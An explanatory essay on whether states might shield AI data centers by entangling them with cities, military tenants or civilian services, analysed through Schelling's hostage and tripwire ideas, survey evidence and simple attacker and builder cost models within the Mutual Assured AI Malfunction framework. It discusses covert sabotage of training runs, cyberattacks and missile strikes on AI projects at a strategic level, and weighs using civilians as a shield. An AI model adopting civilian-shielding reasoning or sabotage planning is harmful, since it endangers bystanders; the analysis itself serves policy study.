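# Mixing AI Data Centers with Civilian and Military Sites as a Shield Against Attack

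## What does it mean to shield AI compute by mixing it with other things?

A government's choice of where to build a large AI training site affects both the cost and what else an enemy would hit by attacking it. Empty desert offers cheap land and room for a power plant, and a missile strike there would destroy chips and perhaps kill workers on duty. The edge of a city offers workers and an existing electricity grid, but a missile that missed the site could kill residents. A military base has guards and fences, and a strike there would also hit a country's armed forces.

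A state that fears such an attack might use these differences on purpose. It could tie its AI compute (the chips, buildings, power and cooling used to train and run AI systems) to something an attacker would rather not harm, hoping the attacker will leave all of it alone. This is a form of entanglement, which means any connection between AI compute and something else, such as civilians, military work or nuclear command, that makes it hard to attack one without harming or threatening the other. The opposite policy is separation, which means keeping AI compute away from cities, or military computing away from civilian computing, in a way that other states can see.

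### Why data centers are exposed

Large data centers are easy for an enemy to find and fairly easy to damage. Brookings' scoping paper *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes them as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable. The largest need gigawatts of electricity, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor. An attacker who disables the cooling, transformers or generators can take a whole cluster offline without damaging any chips. According to Hendrycks and Khoja's *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), the most advanced data centers are so large, and give off so much heat, that their owners cannot easily put them underground. Owners can pay for reinforced walls, air defenses and drone jamming, but Brookings doubts that these would reliably hold off a sustained swarm of cheap drones or protect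 the power supply outside the fence. Because hardening is expensive and guarantees little, a state has some reason to ask whether a data center's surroundings could help protect it.

How freely a data center's surroundings can be chosen depends on what the site is for. Training is the long computation that produces an AI model, and inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. Users notice delay, so companies benefit from placing inference near them, and a site that serves a city may well be in or beside it for that reason alone. Training can go almost anywhere with enough power. It also concentrates a lot of value in one facility that would take much time and money to replace, and a rival worried about a state's future capabilities has more reason to attack a training site than an inference site.

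The distinction is less clear in practice, because developers run a lot of inference for their own research, and Brookings counts that work as part of developing frontier models. The same chips can often do both jobs, so a foreign intelligence service observing a building from outside may not know which job the building is used for.

### Four kinds of tie

AI compute can have four kinds of tie to other things, and a site can have any one of them without the rest.

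The simplest tie is **nearness to people**. Suppose a company puts an inference site in a large city to shorten response times, and the site has no military customers and runs nothing that anyone urgently needs. An attacker could destroy it without weakening the country's defenses or interrupting a vital service. If the attacker holds back, it is because the strike would kill people nearby, which would bring condemnation abroad, trouble at home or revenge. This tie helps deter attacks with explosives but does very little to deter attacks with malicious code, since corrupting a training run does not hurt the neighbors.

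**Co-tenancy** means running military and civilian work in the same data center, which may be far from where people live. A strike on the building is also a strike on the forces of the state whose military work it hosts, and may provoke retaliation in kind. But hosting military work may also give an attacker a reason to strike. Brookings reports that after Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East in March 2026, Iranian state media claimed the Revolutionary Guard had targeted the one in Bahrain for its role in supporting US military and intelligence operations.

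**Civilian dependence on the service** can discourage an attack even when no civilians or soldiers are near the data center. A remote desert site can run a bank's payment system or a hospital's records from hundreds of miles away. An attack would harm those users by causing an outage, so this dependence matters for cyberattacks as much as for missile strikes. Data centers abroad already deliver AI services to users worldwide, so a strike might also cut off people in neutral countries or even firms in the attacker's own. But the restraint lasts only as long as the dependence, and an attacker has much less reason to hold back if the operator can move the hospital's work to another site within minutes.

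The remaining kind is a **link to nuclear or other command systems**. Its best-documented example comes from nuclear forces and doesn't involve an AI data center. In *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) note that the United States openly acknowledges that its early-warning satellites and radars can both warn of a nuclear strike and trigger defenses against conventional missiles. In a conventional war, an enemy might attack the satellites only to get its own conventional missiles past those defenses, but Washington might think the enemy was preparing a nuclear strike. This danger is called inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows because one side misreads the intent behind the other's deliberate act. A data center that processed early-warning data would pose the same problem, even if a strike on it killed nobody and interrupted no civilian service.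 Cyber operations also carry this risk because, as Acton and colleagues warn, the target state could mistake code planted only to gather intelligence for code meant to do damage.

Sites will often combine several of these ties, and if a government removes one, the others remain. For example, moving a data center from a city to the desert takes the neighbors out of danger, but a hospital may still depend on its service and the military may still be a tenant.

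### Deliberate and incidental entanglement

Most reasons for mixing AI data centers with other sites have nothing to do with war. A company builds near its users because they want fast answers, and an army rents computing from a commercial provider because building its own would cost more. Entanglement that arises from cost or convenience is incidental. It becomes deliberate when a state creates the tie, or refuses to undo it, because it wants an attacker to hesitate.

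The phrase "refuses to undo it" matters because a tie made for convenience may later be kept as policy. In a similar nuclear case, Acton and colleagues suggest that China may not want to separate its nuclear from its non-nuclear forces, partly because separation might weaken its ability to deter American attacks on the non-nuclear ones. They also note that separation would be organizationally hard for the Chinese missile force. In Russia, they expect the main barrier to be money. An outside observer who sees only the mixed forces cannot tell how much each reason contributes.

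The motive for placing a data center near other sites is also hard to judge, though the extra money a state spends to put it there gives some indication. An inference site in a city needs no strategic explanation. A training site beside a city would be more suspicious if it sat on expensive land when cheaper land with good power was available elsewhere. Even then, the planners might have had innocent reasons, because grid connections, construction labor and local permits are scarce in parts of the United States, and the city site might have been the one they could finish. The motive doesn't change the danger to people living nearby, but a rival who thinks the location was chosen as cover will wonder what the state has to protect.

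### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by making the action look less attractive, and strategists have long distinguished two kinds. Deterrence by denial reduces the attacker's hope of success. The Royal Australian Navy's *Deterrence by Denial* (2025), an annotated bibliography, traces the concept to a 1960 definition in which the defender has "the capability to deny the other party any gains" from the move. Deterrence by punishment threatens consequences that would make even a successful attack not worthwhile. *Refining MAIM*, a single-author essay in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, gives a standard example of each. Arming an ally so that it can resist an invasion is denial, and threatening the invader with economic sanctions is punishment.

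Air defenses that shoot down drones attacking a data center would be denial. So would a spare site that takes over the work, because the attacker would then gain little from destroying the original. A threat to bomb the attacker's own data centers in return would be punishment.

Mixing does not fit fully under either deterrence by denial or deterrence by punishment. Apartment blocks do not stop a missile or protect the chips, so mixing denies the attacker very little. It resembles punishment because it makes the consequences of an attack worse for the attacker. When a data center is close to people or civilians depend on it, some of those consequences follow from the attack itself, without the defender carrying out any threat. When it has a military tenant or a command link, the attacker mostly fears the defender's response, which is ordinary punishment. *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs*,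 a journal article on denial strategies, finds that denial and punishment overlap. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs center, lists "deterrence by entanglement" as a newer strategy beside the two classic ones.

The connection between AI compute and whatever is meant to shield it has to matter to the attacker. Perry World House, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, stresses that a deterrer must know what its adversary values. If a hospital depends on a data center, an attacker who doesn't know this, or doesn't care, has no reason to hold back for the hospital's sake.

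### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Much of the argument about attacking data centers, and so about shielding them, concerns a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang set it out in a 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*. Superintelligence means AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that controlled one might dominate every other state, and a state that lost control of one might endanger them all, so the three expect no great power to wait passively while a rival builds it. Each would threaten to disable the other's project, and the threat would discourage both from trying. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after being attacked.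 Hendrycks and Khoja insist, however, that MAIM rests on preemption rather than retaliation. A state may strike a project that it sees as an imminent threat, even though nobody has attacked that state yet.

A maiming attack is any attack meant to disable a rival's AI project. The proposal arranges these attacks on an escalation ladder that starts with covert sabotage, such as quietly spoiling a training run, and rises through overt cyberattacks and kinetic attacks (physical ones, with missiles or drones) to broader hostilities that threaten assets unrelated to AI. According to MIRI, escalating in steps gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether milder measures are enough. Kinetic attack is meant as a last resort, but *Against racing to AGI (2025)* warns that better surveillance and security could make sabotage and cyberattack unworkable, leaving only the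 threat of missiles and a "dangerously unstable situation". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)* describes a similar regime, in which stability depends on each side having enough visibility into the other's work and enough ability to sabotage it. MIRI doubts the second condition because it thinks sabotage, a form of denial, would probably only delay a determined rival. The deterrent would then have to rely on the top rung, which is a form of punishment and far more dangerous.

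Under MAIM, a state threatens to strike in order to deter a rival from building the AI. A shield reverses these roles, because the builder tries to deter the strike by surrounding its data center with things the other side fears to hit. The kinds of attack a shield discourages depend on how the data center is tied to its surroundings. Placing it in a city gives an attacker more reason to avoid missiles but has little effect on covert sabotage. If civilians depend on the data center, the attacker also has reason to avoid a cyberattack that would shut it down. If it is linked to military command, even an intrusion for spying could be risky.

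### The two rival claims

The case for mixing is that an attacker weighs the benefits of a strike against its consequences. The consequences of striking an isolated training site might seem minor, perhaps minor enough to risk. If the same strike would also kill civilians, cut off hospitals or hit a nuclear power's forces, the attacker has more reason to leave the site alone, which makes the state that built it safer.

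The case for separation is that an attacker may not be deterred. If AI compute is kept apart from cities and military systems, and rivals can see this, a strike can be limited to the machines, and the attacked state is more likely to understand the attacker's intent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang favor separation and advise placing AI infrastructure far from population centers.

Both sides can accept that mixing gives a rival more reason not to attack. They disagree about how a frightened rival would respond. If it usually holds back, mixing prevents strikes. But if it believes the project threatens its survival, it may strike anyway, hitting the people and systems tied to the site along with the chips.

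## How could mixing deter an attack?

The argument that a rival would usually hold back draws on two ideas from Thomas Schelling, the American economist whose books *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) shaped Cold War thinking about deterrence. The first is that exposing people to harm, as with hostages, can restrain a government. The second is that a force too weak to win can still make a threat of war believable by acting as a tripwire. Schelling was thinking of nuclear weapons and West Berlin, so both ideas need some adjustment to apply to data centers.

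### Hostages

In deterrence theory, a hostage is something valued whose exposure to harm restrains one of the parties. Schelling recalls in *The Strategy of Conflict* that ancient rulers exchanged hostages to secure agreements. A king whose son lived at a rival's court had good reason to keep his word. Schelling saw the nuclear balance as a vast modern version of this practice. Neither Washington nor Moscow could protect its cities from the other's missiles, so each government knew that its own people would die in any war it started. He concluded that stability depended more on protecting the weapons from surprise attack than on protecting the people.

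In these examples the hostage restrains whoever values it, as the king's son restrained the king and the residents of Chicago restrained the American government. For mixing to deter an attack, the civilians living around a data center have to restrain the attacker, to whom they are foreigners. By Schelling's ordinary logic they might restrain the defender instead, because a rival could pressure the defender's government by threatening a data center it built beside half a million people.

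The shield therefore works only if the attacker has its own reason not to kill these people, whether compassion, concern about what outsiders and its own voters will think, or fear of revenge.

There is some evidence that voters in democracies mind when military action kills foreign civilians. In *Civilian casualties and public support for military action*, Johns and Davies ran four survey experiments on representative samples in the United States and Britain, adding information about civilian deaths to short descriptions of Western military action. According to Peace Science Digest's summary of the study, *More Civilian Casualties, Less Support for Military Action*, support for strikes fell as civilian deaths rose, regardless of who the victims were or how the survey described them.

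It's not clear how far this applies to a strike on an AI project, partly because the attacker may not be a democracy. In *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, Emily Harding doubts that Iran or Russia would respect the legal line between combatants and technology companies. A government that ignores that line may not worry much about people near a company's data center either. Even a democratic public might accept more deaths if it believed that the data center threatened its country's survival. An attacker can also reduce deaths, for example by warning residents to leave or by using smaller and more accurate weapons, which weakens the shield even if the attacker still cares about killing civilians.

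Traditional hostages, people the attacker already values, avoid some of these problems. If the attacker's own banks rent space in the data center, or its citizens work there, a strike hurts people its government has to answer to, so the defender doesn't need to rely on anyone's compassion. But a government planning an attack can first bring its citizens home and move its banks' data, and the defender would have to let a rival's companies into a building it wants to keep secure.

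The hostage argument is strong because the deterrent doesn't require the defender to act during a crisis. A government that promises to retaliate may lose its nerve, but it can't move a data center it has already built in a city, and the rival knows this. Whether people die then depends only on the rival's decision. Schelling described this as leaving the other side the "last clear chance" to avoid disaster. The government can still evacuate the neighborhood, but it would lose much of the protection. If it refuses to evacuate, it can hardly claim that the residents' presence near the data center is unintentional.

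### Tripwires

A tripwire is an asset or force too weak to stop an attack, placed so that attacking it makes retaliation likely. Schelling's example was the Western garrison in Berlin, a city surrounded by Soviet-controlled territory. The garrison's roughly 12,000 troops, some 7,000 of them American, could not have held the city against the Red Army. "Bluntly, they can die," Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence*, and he thought their deaths would force Washington to keep fighting. Dan Reiter and Paul Poast quote the passage in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), a critique of the idea.

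The garrison was meant to make the United States' promise to defend its allies more believable. The Soviet Union might have doubted that an American president would risk losing New York to defend West Berlin. A president who wants to stay out of a war can usually find a loophole in a treaty, but it would be harder to ignore an attack that had just killed American soldiers. Reiter and Poast also quote the strategist Glenn Snyder, who wrote in 1961 that a tripwire existed to involve the outside nuclear powers "by means of something stronger than a treaty contract."

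The same doubt arises when a small state hosts a powerful ally's computing. Suppose an American company runs a large data center in a Gulf state. The host may have little ability to punish an attacker, and the attacker may doubt that the United States would fight over a data center abroad. The host could try to remove that doubt by inviting American military work into the building, or by having American crews operate the air defenses around it. An attack would then be likely to kill Americans or damage American forces. Foreign commercial tenants might also deter an attack, though less strongly, because their governments would have an interest in what happened.

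A tripwire adds less deterrence at home, because a government clearly cares about its own territory. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, note that most American and Chinese data centers will be inside their own countries' borders, which they think gives some protection against all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. Stationing soldiers at such a site could still add a little deterrence, because a government can overlook damaged property more easily than dead soldiers.

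Schelling also explained how a garrison could deter an attack even if no sane government would start a nuclear war over it. The government only has to create a situation that might get out of hand, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance." If a strike on a data center killed several hundred people, the government might not want a wider war, but it would probably put its forces on alert, and its ships and aircraft would operate closer to the attacker's. Someone might then misread a radar signal or fire without orders. Even a small chance of this leading to a catastrophic war can be enough to deter the strike.

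### Do tripwires work?

Reiter and Poast think that governments have greatly overrated tripwires. They argue that the deaths of a few soldiers may not create much pressure to fight, and that an attacker that expects retaliation may still go ahead if it can finish before anyone can stop it.

Reiter and Poast support the objection about public pressure with many examples. After attacks killed American peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, the public did not demand a larger war, and the United States eventually withdrew from both places. In the autumn of 1941, German submarine attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 Americans, yet President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation and naval recruitment fell by 15 percent. Leaders also have some control over how the public reacts. Reiter and Poast cite work by Rachel Stein, who found that leaders can draw on a vengeful public's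 support for war, but that this support doesn't force a reluctant leader to fight. A tripwire may therefore help a president who already wants to retaliate but do little to compel one who doesn't.

The garrison in West Berlin, the most famous apparent success, may not have prevented an attack. According to Reiter and Poast, archives that opened after Schelling wrote show that neither Stalin in 1948 nor Khrushchev later intended to invade West Berlin. East German and Soviet officials discussed refugees, recognition and closing the border, but not an invasion, even as a contingency. This is good evidence against Schelling's view that the garrison deterred an invasion, but it isn't conclusive, because the garrison could be the reason they never considered one.

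Korea allows a comparison between a large American force and a small one. When Kim Il Sung asked Stalin in March 1949 to support an invasion of the South, Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there were up to 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin refused. By September the North Koreans estimated that only 500 to 2,400 Americans remained, and American officials privately called the remaining force a "trip-wire." Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950 and insisted that it be over before the Americans could respond.

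Reiter and Poast don't claim that the troop withdrawal alone caused the war. Other historians have blamed Secretary of State Dean Acheson's January 1950 speech, which seemed to leave South Korea outside the American defense perimeter, although Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed it as a "smokescreen." The case is further complicated because the United States did intervene, within days. Stalin and Kim had misjudged how it would respond, and the presence of a few hundred Americans in South Korea had not convinced them otherwise.

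Their remaining case is weaker because it is hypothetical. Britain had no troops in Belgium before July 1914, but they argue that a substantial British force there would have deterred Germany from invading, and that a small one probably would not have. German planners did write that British troops in Belgium would make a German advance very difficult.

Political scientists Steven Ward and Paul Musgrave used surveys to test the public's side of the argument. They describe their first experiment in *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (Good Authority, 2018). They recruited 1,200 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed each person five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. The scenarios varied at random in 15 respects, including how many American troops, if any, were stationed in the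 victim country. This design, called conjoint analysis, lets researchers estimate the effect of each feature separately.

The presence of tens of thousands of American troops raised support for intervention by only about three percentage points, and a few thousand troops had about the same effect. An alliance treaty raised it by about five points. Respondents cared far more about how the war was likely to go. Support was about 15 points lower when the intervention would probably fail than when it would almost certainly succeed, and about 17 points lower when they expected more than 10,000 American casualties than when they expected several hundred.

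Ward and Musgrave acknowledged an important gap in that experiment. A tripwire is supposed to work through the deaths of troops, but nobody had attacked the troops in the scenarios, who were merely nearby. Their working paper *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) used scenarios in which the troops were attacked. Support for escalation rose only modestly, and the pattern looked more like a desire for revenge than concern for the country's reputation. Their journal article *The tripwire effect* (2023) concludes that the effect is "at best, far weaker" than analysts and policymakers commonly assume.

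These results concern American public opinion, and a president can retaliate before public opinion is known. Other evidence is more favorable to tripwires. Reiter and Poast themselves mention a survey in which many respondents supported a nuclear attack on Iranian civilians after a deadly Iranian attack on American forces, and revenge was a key reason. *Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani, 2017) used data since the Second World War and found that deterrence held better when a larger share of American military power was on an ally's soil, and failed more often when a larger share was nearby but not on it. This supports putting forces at the place they protect, but it doesn't show that a small force is enough. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, a 2018 University of Chicago dissertation, argues that small forces can commit a government to respond, through a nationalism that its theory treats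 as universal.

The objection about speed matters more for a data center than it did in Korea. A missile strike can be over in minutes, so the attacker has what it wanted before anyone decides how to respond. Reinforcements can't arrive in time to save the chips, and retaliation can't restore the lost months of training. But the attacker gains no territory from the strike. Taking the South might have made North Korea harder to dislodge, while bombing a data center leaves the attacker no better protected than before.

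### A model of the attacker's decision

A simple model helps to show how much the shield has to accomplish. Suppose a rival will strike a data center if

s·V > c + p·E + H

The left side is the expected gain, where V is the value to the rival of stopping the project and s is the chance that the strike succeeds. The right side is the expected cost, where c is the direct cost of the operation, p is the chance that the strike leads to a wider conflict, and E is the loss that conflict would cause the rival. H is the weight the rival puts on harm to civilians, including any condemnation that would follow. Of the reasons for restraint discussed above, compassion and outside opinion belong in H, and fear of retaliation belongs in p·E.

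The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. In each case the strike has an 80 percent chance of success. The rival loses 10 by carrying it out and would lose another 400 if it led to a wider conflict.

| Case | Expected gain | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote site, V = 100, p = 0.1, H = 0 | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 10 + 40 + 0 = 50 | Strike |
| Mixed site, V = 100, p = 0.3, H = 20 | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 10 + 120 + 20 = 150 | No strike |
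| Mixed site, V = 250, p = 0.3, H = 20 | 0.8 × 250 = 200 | 10 + 120 + 20 = 150 | Strike |

Mixing triples the rival's expected cost, which prevents the strike when V is 100 but not when V is 250. With these figures, a rival attacks the remote site if V is above 62.5 and the mixed site if V is above 187.5, so mixing changes the decision only for rivals whose V falls between those two values.

Most of the protection comes from the fear of a wider conflict, since the rise in p accounts for 80 of the 100 that mixing adds to the expected cost. This is why the tripwire studies matter so much. If deaths at the site raise the chance of retaliation only from 0.1 to 0.15, and the rival doesn't care about foreign civilians, the expected cost is 70. That is less than the expected gain of 80, so the rival strikes. If the same rival puts a weight of 20 on civilian harm, the cost rises to 90 and it doesn't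 strike. A weak tripwire can still change a close decision, but it probably can't protect a site that the rival badly wants to destroy.

If E, the rival's loss from a wider conflict, were 4,000 instead of 400, as it might be in a nuclear war, then attacking even the remote site would have an expected cost of 410. The rival wouldn't attack it, so mixing would be unnecessary. A nuclear power building on its own soil may be in roughly this position if its rivals believe a strike has a real chance of leading to nuclear war. The case for mixing is stronger where rivals doubt the threat of retaliation but don't dismiss it.

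V is the hardest number to estimate because it depends on what the rival believes about the future. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss the belief that AI as capable as the most competent humans would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. A government that believes this has an incentive to start a preventive war, especially if the leading state can't credibly promise not to use its AI for domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning the race would bring such complete power. But a rival acts on its own belief, so V could be very large even if that belief is wrong.

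Mixing can itself raise V, most clearly when the site takes on military work. A rival that strikes a purely civilian training site only stops a future capability. If the building also processes intelligence or helps to plan operations, the same strike weakens the armed forces that the rival may be about to fight. Suppose that military tenants account for the whole rise in p from 0.1 to 0.3, which adds 80 to the rival's expected cost. If they also raise V by more than 100, they add more than 80 to its expected gain, and the site is worse protected than it was without them. In general, a tie to something else helps only if it adds more to p·E + H than to s·V. Holding a hospital's records probably helps, since destroying them gains the rival nothing, but hosting an air force's targeting system may well leave the site less protected.

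The model treats the decision as a single choice, but a rival can wait, and waiting becomes less attractive as a project nears completion. It also assumes that the rival knows what is in the building, but a rival that only suspects a military tenant may raise V to account for military work that isn't there. Its most serious simplification is that it allows for only one way to attack.

### Which attacks does the shield discourage?

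Covert sabotage is the first attack on MAIM's escalation ladder, one step above spying. A rival can choose the step that offers the best result for the risk, and a shield affects some steps much more than others.

Neighbors and hospitals that rely on the data center don't deter spying, because spying kills nobody and interrupts no service. Sharing a data center with the military may even attract spies, because one intrusion might reach both a company's models and an army's data. The main exception is a data center linked to nuclear command, where the risk of inadvertent escalation gives spies a reason to hold back.

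Selective sabotage is almost as hard to deter. Suppose a saboteur expects only to delay the project and values that delay at 40. The attempt has an even chance of success, uses resources worth 5, and carries a 2 percent chance of starting a conflict in which the saboteur loses 400. The expected gain of 20 exceeds the expected loss of 13, so the saboteur goes ahead. Putting the data center in a city changes none of these figures. Having other users depend on the building changes them only if the sabotage spreads from the training run to those users, which a careful attacker will try to prevent.

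Sabotage is also deniable, which lowers the chance of retaliation. *Denying the Obvious* (*International Organization*, 2024) examines why covert acts often avoid escalation even when everyone can guess who was responsible. The United States, for instance, refused for years to acknowledge its drone campaign in Pakistan despite wide press coverage. The article reports three survey experiments, with 954, 477 and 492 respondents. In each, about half the respondents, chosen at random, read that the attacking country denied responsibility. The experiments measured support for escalation on a 100-point scale that combined condemnation, sanctions, airstrikes and war.

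The *Appendix to Denying the Obvious* reports that denial lowered support by about 14 points in the first experiment and 20 in the second, but only about 3 in the third, where the result is too weak to rely on. Much of the effect seems to have come from respondents being less certain who was to blame. If governments react even somewhat like these respondents, a rival that wants to damage a shielded data center has good reason to do so covertly, because denial can offset some of the extra risk the shield creates.

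Civilian dependence helps deter an overt cyberattack that would shut down the whole building, or an attack on power, water or data lines that the data center shares with a city. Vogt and Kollars point out that an enemy can target the local infrastructure data centers depend on, as well as the data centers themselves. But many of the largest new sites will share less of this infrastructure. A proposed campus in rural Utah would have its own gas pipeline feeding a nine-gigawatt power station, so an attack on that pipeline would cut off few other users.

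The shield has the most effect against missile and drone attacks, where all four kinds of tie can matter at once. Launching a missile is also hard to deny, although a government might supply drones to an armed group and blame the group. The shield matters less in a general war. Once two states are already bombing each other's bases and power stations, the wider conflict that the attacker feared has begun, and p·E no longer gives the attacker much reason to spare one more building.

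A shield against missiles may push a rival toward sabotage instead of open attack. That could be a benefit, since sabotage is less likely to kill anyone. But this depends on sabotage remaining possible. If the networks were very secure, the rival would have to either accept the project or attack despite the shield.

### Other ways to protect a data center

A state that wants to discourage a strike has several other options, none of which requires placing civilians nearby. Most of them work by changing s, V or p, and the model shows what each would have to achieve.

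**Dispersal** means splitting the computing among several places. Suppose a project occupies four remote sites and can continue unless the rival destroys all of them. If each strike has an 80 percent chance of success, all four succeed about 41 percent of the time. With V at 100, the expected gain falls from 80 to about 41, while the direct cost rises from 10 to 40. Even if four strikes are no more likely to cause a wider conflict than one, the total cost is 80, which exceeds the gain, so the rival does not attack. With V at 250, the expected gain is about 102, so the rival attacks.

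The industry is mostly concentrating its data centers, because training works best when the chips are close together and exchange data quickly. Vogt and Kollars describe planned campuses of 11 gigawatts in Texas and 7.2 gigawatts in Montana that put enormous economic and military value in a few fixed places. Dispersing data centers would sacrifice some efficiency for safety, which a company racing its competitors may not want to do.

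**Air defense** lowers s, the chance that a strike succeeds. The remote site in the example becomes safe from a rival with V at 100 once s drops below 50 percent, but for a rival with V at 250, s has to drop below 20 percent, which is hard to achieve against cheap drones that arrive in large numbers. Companies can't provide much air defense themselves. As Harding points out in her CSIS essay, they have good security teams but no armies or air defenses, so they depend on a government that has other things to protect.

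**Spare capacity** lowers V. It is practical for many ordinary cloud services but harder for a frontier training run, since few developers can afford to leave a second cluster of the same size idle. They can at least store copies of a partly trained model elsewhere, so that a strike would destroy the chips and delay training by some months but would not destroy the model. Whether this is enough to deter an attack depends on how much the rival values a delay.

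**Declared retaliation** raises p directly. Harding wants the United States to announce that it will treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the country. She would leave vague which companies count, so that Washington keeps some freedom of action, and answer the first test of the policy with "decisive force." If such a declaration raised the rival's estimate of p from 0.1 to 0.2, the expected cost of striking the remote site would rise from 50 to 90. With V at 100, the rival would hold back, as it did from the mixed site.

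Declarations are easy to make and to doubt, which is why governments turned to tripwires. A declaration that is vague about which companies it covers is even easier to doubt, because a rival can hope that its target falls outside the promise. But if tripwires are as weak as the surveys suggest, a mixed site may not be much more convincing than a declaration by a government with a record of keeping its word.

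A state can also combine these measures. Suppose air defenses reduce the chance of a successful strike on the remote site to 35 percent and a believable threat raises p to 0.2. A rival with V at 250 then faces an expected gain of 87.5 and an expected cost of 90, so it does not attack, although it would have attacked the mixed site. Different numbers could change this result, and good air defenses cost far more than a building permit in a city. Mixing is most tempting for a state that can afford few interceptors and whose threats of retaliation are unlikely to deter a rival, such as a small country that hosts a powerful ally's data centers.

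## Why do proposals for mutual deterrence tell states to build data centers far from cities?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposes MAIM, advises states to build large AI data centers in remote areas so that cities stay out of the crossfire if a rival attacks one. The paper calls this principle city avoidance. A small country that put its ally's data centers in a city would be doing the opposite.

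The advice takes up three sentences of a long paper and is about limiting the harm an attack would do. Those sentences don't claim that rivals are less likely to attack a remote site. The paper treats missile strikes as a last resort, so remote siting is mostly a precaution. The protection is incomplete because the paper's escalation ladder also includes attacks on the power plants that supply data centers. A city that shares a power plant with a data center a hundred miles away could lose its electricity even if no missile came near it.

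### The rest of the advice

Building data centers far from cities is one of several measures meant to keep MAIM from turning into a wider war. Another is to leave data centers unfortified. Hendrycks and colleagues compare fortification to anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles. During the Cold War, a superpower with good enough defenses might have been tempted to strike first, expecting to survive the retaliation. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty to limit such systems. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings about data centers, because even a rumor of fortification could convince a rival that a state was preparing a bid for dominance. In their reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja add that if a state hardened its project and dismissed demands to negotiate, others would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent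 intentions.

The paper also calls for a visible distinction between projects that could upset the balance of power and ordinary AI services. States would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, in the spirit of the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. An attacker that knows which data centers run only consumer services has less reason to hit them.

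Inspections matter because rivals cannot infer what a data center is doing from how far it is from cities. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against an American "Manhattan Project" that would gather top researchers and chips in a desert compound to build superintelligence. They expect the project to alarm China and risk a preemptive attack even though the compound would be remote.

### Why not bury the data centers?

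A state that wanted to protect its data centers without endangering a city might put them underground. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that nothing can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, but they think burial is a poor solution. They estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as a standard one, adding several years, and that total spending would reach several hundred billion dollars, leaving less for chips. They cite no source for these estimates. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would also be difficult, and expanding the site would be prohibitively hard if the project later needed ten times as many chips.

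Even then, hackers and disloyal employees could damage the project, and the long construction period would give saboteurs more time. A rival could also threaten something unrelated to AI until the builder gave up. In the essay *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, mentions underground data centers and training spread across many sites as ways the United States might keep racing under attack. Delaney counters that defending against these attacks would take enough time and money that China might catch up.

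Placing data centers among civilians is far cheaper than protecting them with rock and concrete, so the objections about cost and delay don't apply. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) therefore need another reason to reject civilian shields.

### Why a working shield would undermine MAIM

Under MAIM, a state holds back from racing to superintelligence because it expects a rival to disable the project before completion. The state has less reason to expect this if it can surround the project with people its rivals are unwilling to kill, so an effective shield would protect a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues don't give this as a reason to build data centers far from cities, but it follows from their argument against fortification.

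A simple model of the builder's choice, like the earlier one of the attacker's, shows what is at stake. The builder races if

(1 − q)·G > q·L

where q is the chance that a rival disables the project, G is what the builder gains by finishing it, and L is what the builder loses if the rival succeeds. Suppose L is 60 and a shield cuts q from 0.8 to 0.3. As before, the numbers are invented.

| Builder's gain from finishing | Exposed site, q = 0.8 | Shielded site, q = 0.3 |
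|---|---|---|
| G = 100 | 20 − 48 = −28, doesn't race | 70 − 18 = 52, races |
| G = 1,000 | 200 − 48 = 152, races | 700 − 18 = 682, races |

When G is 100, a builder whose site would be exposed expects to lose by racing, so it never starts and its rival has nothing to attack. With a shield, the same builder races despite a 30 percent risk that a rival disables the project. The shield makes a rival less likely to attack any given project, but it also leads the builder to start a project that a rival may attack.

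When G is 1,000, the builder races with or without the shield, so the shield's only effect is to cut the chance of a successful attack from 80 percent to 30 percent. A policy that makes strikes less likely can therefore make a race more likely, but only if the threat of sabotage would otherwise have stopped the builder.

Building in a city might lead to fewer strikes but more deaths. Suppose only missiles can disable the project, and a successful strike would kill 50 workers at the remote site or 1,000 people at the city site. If the builder would race at either site, choosing the city raises expected deaths from 40 to 300.

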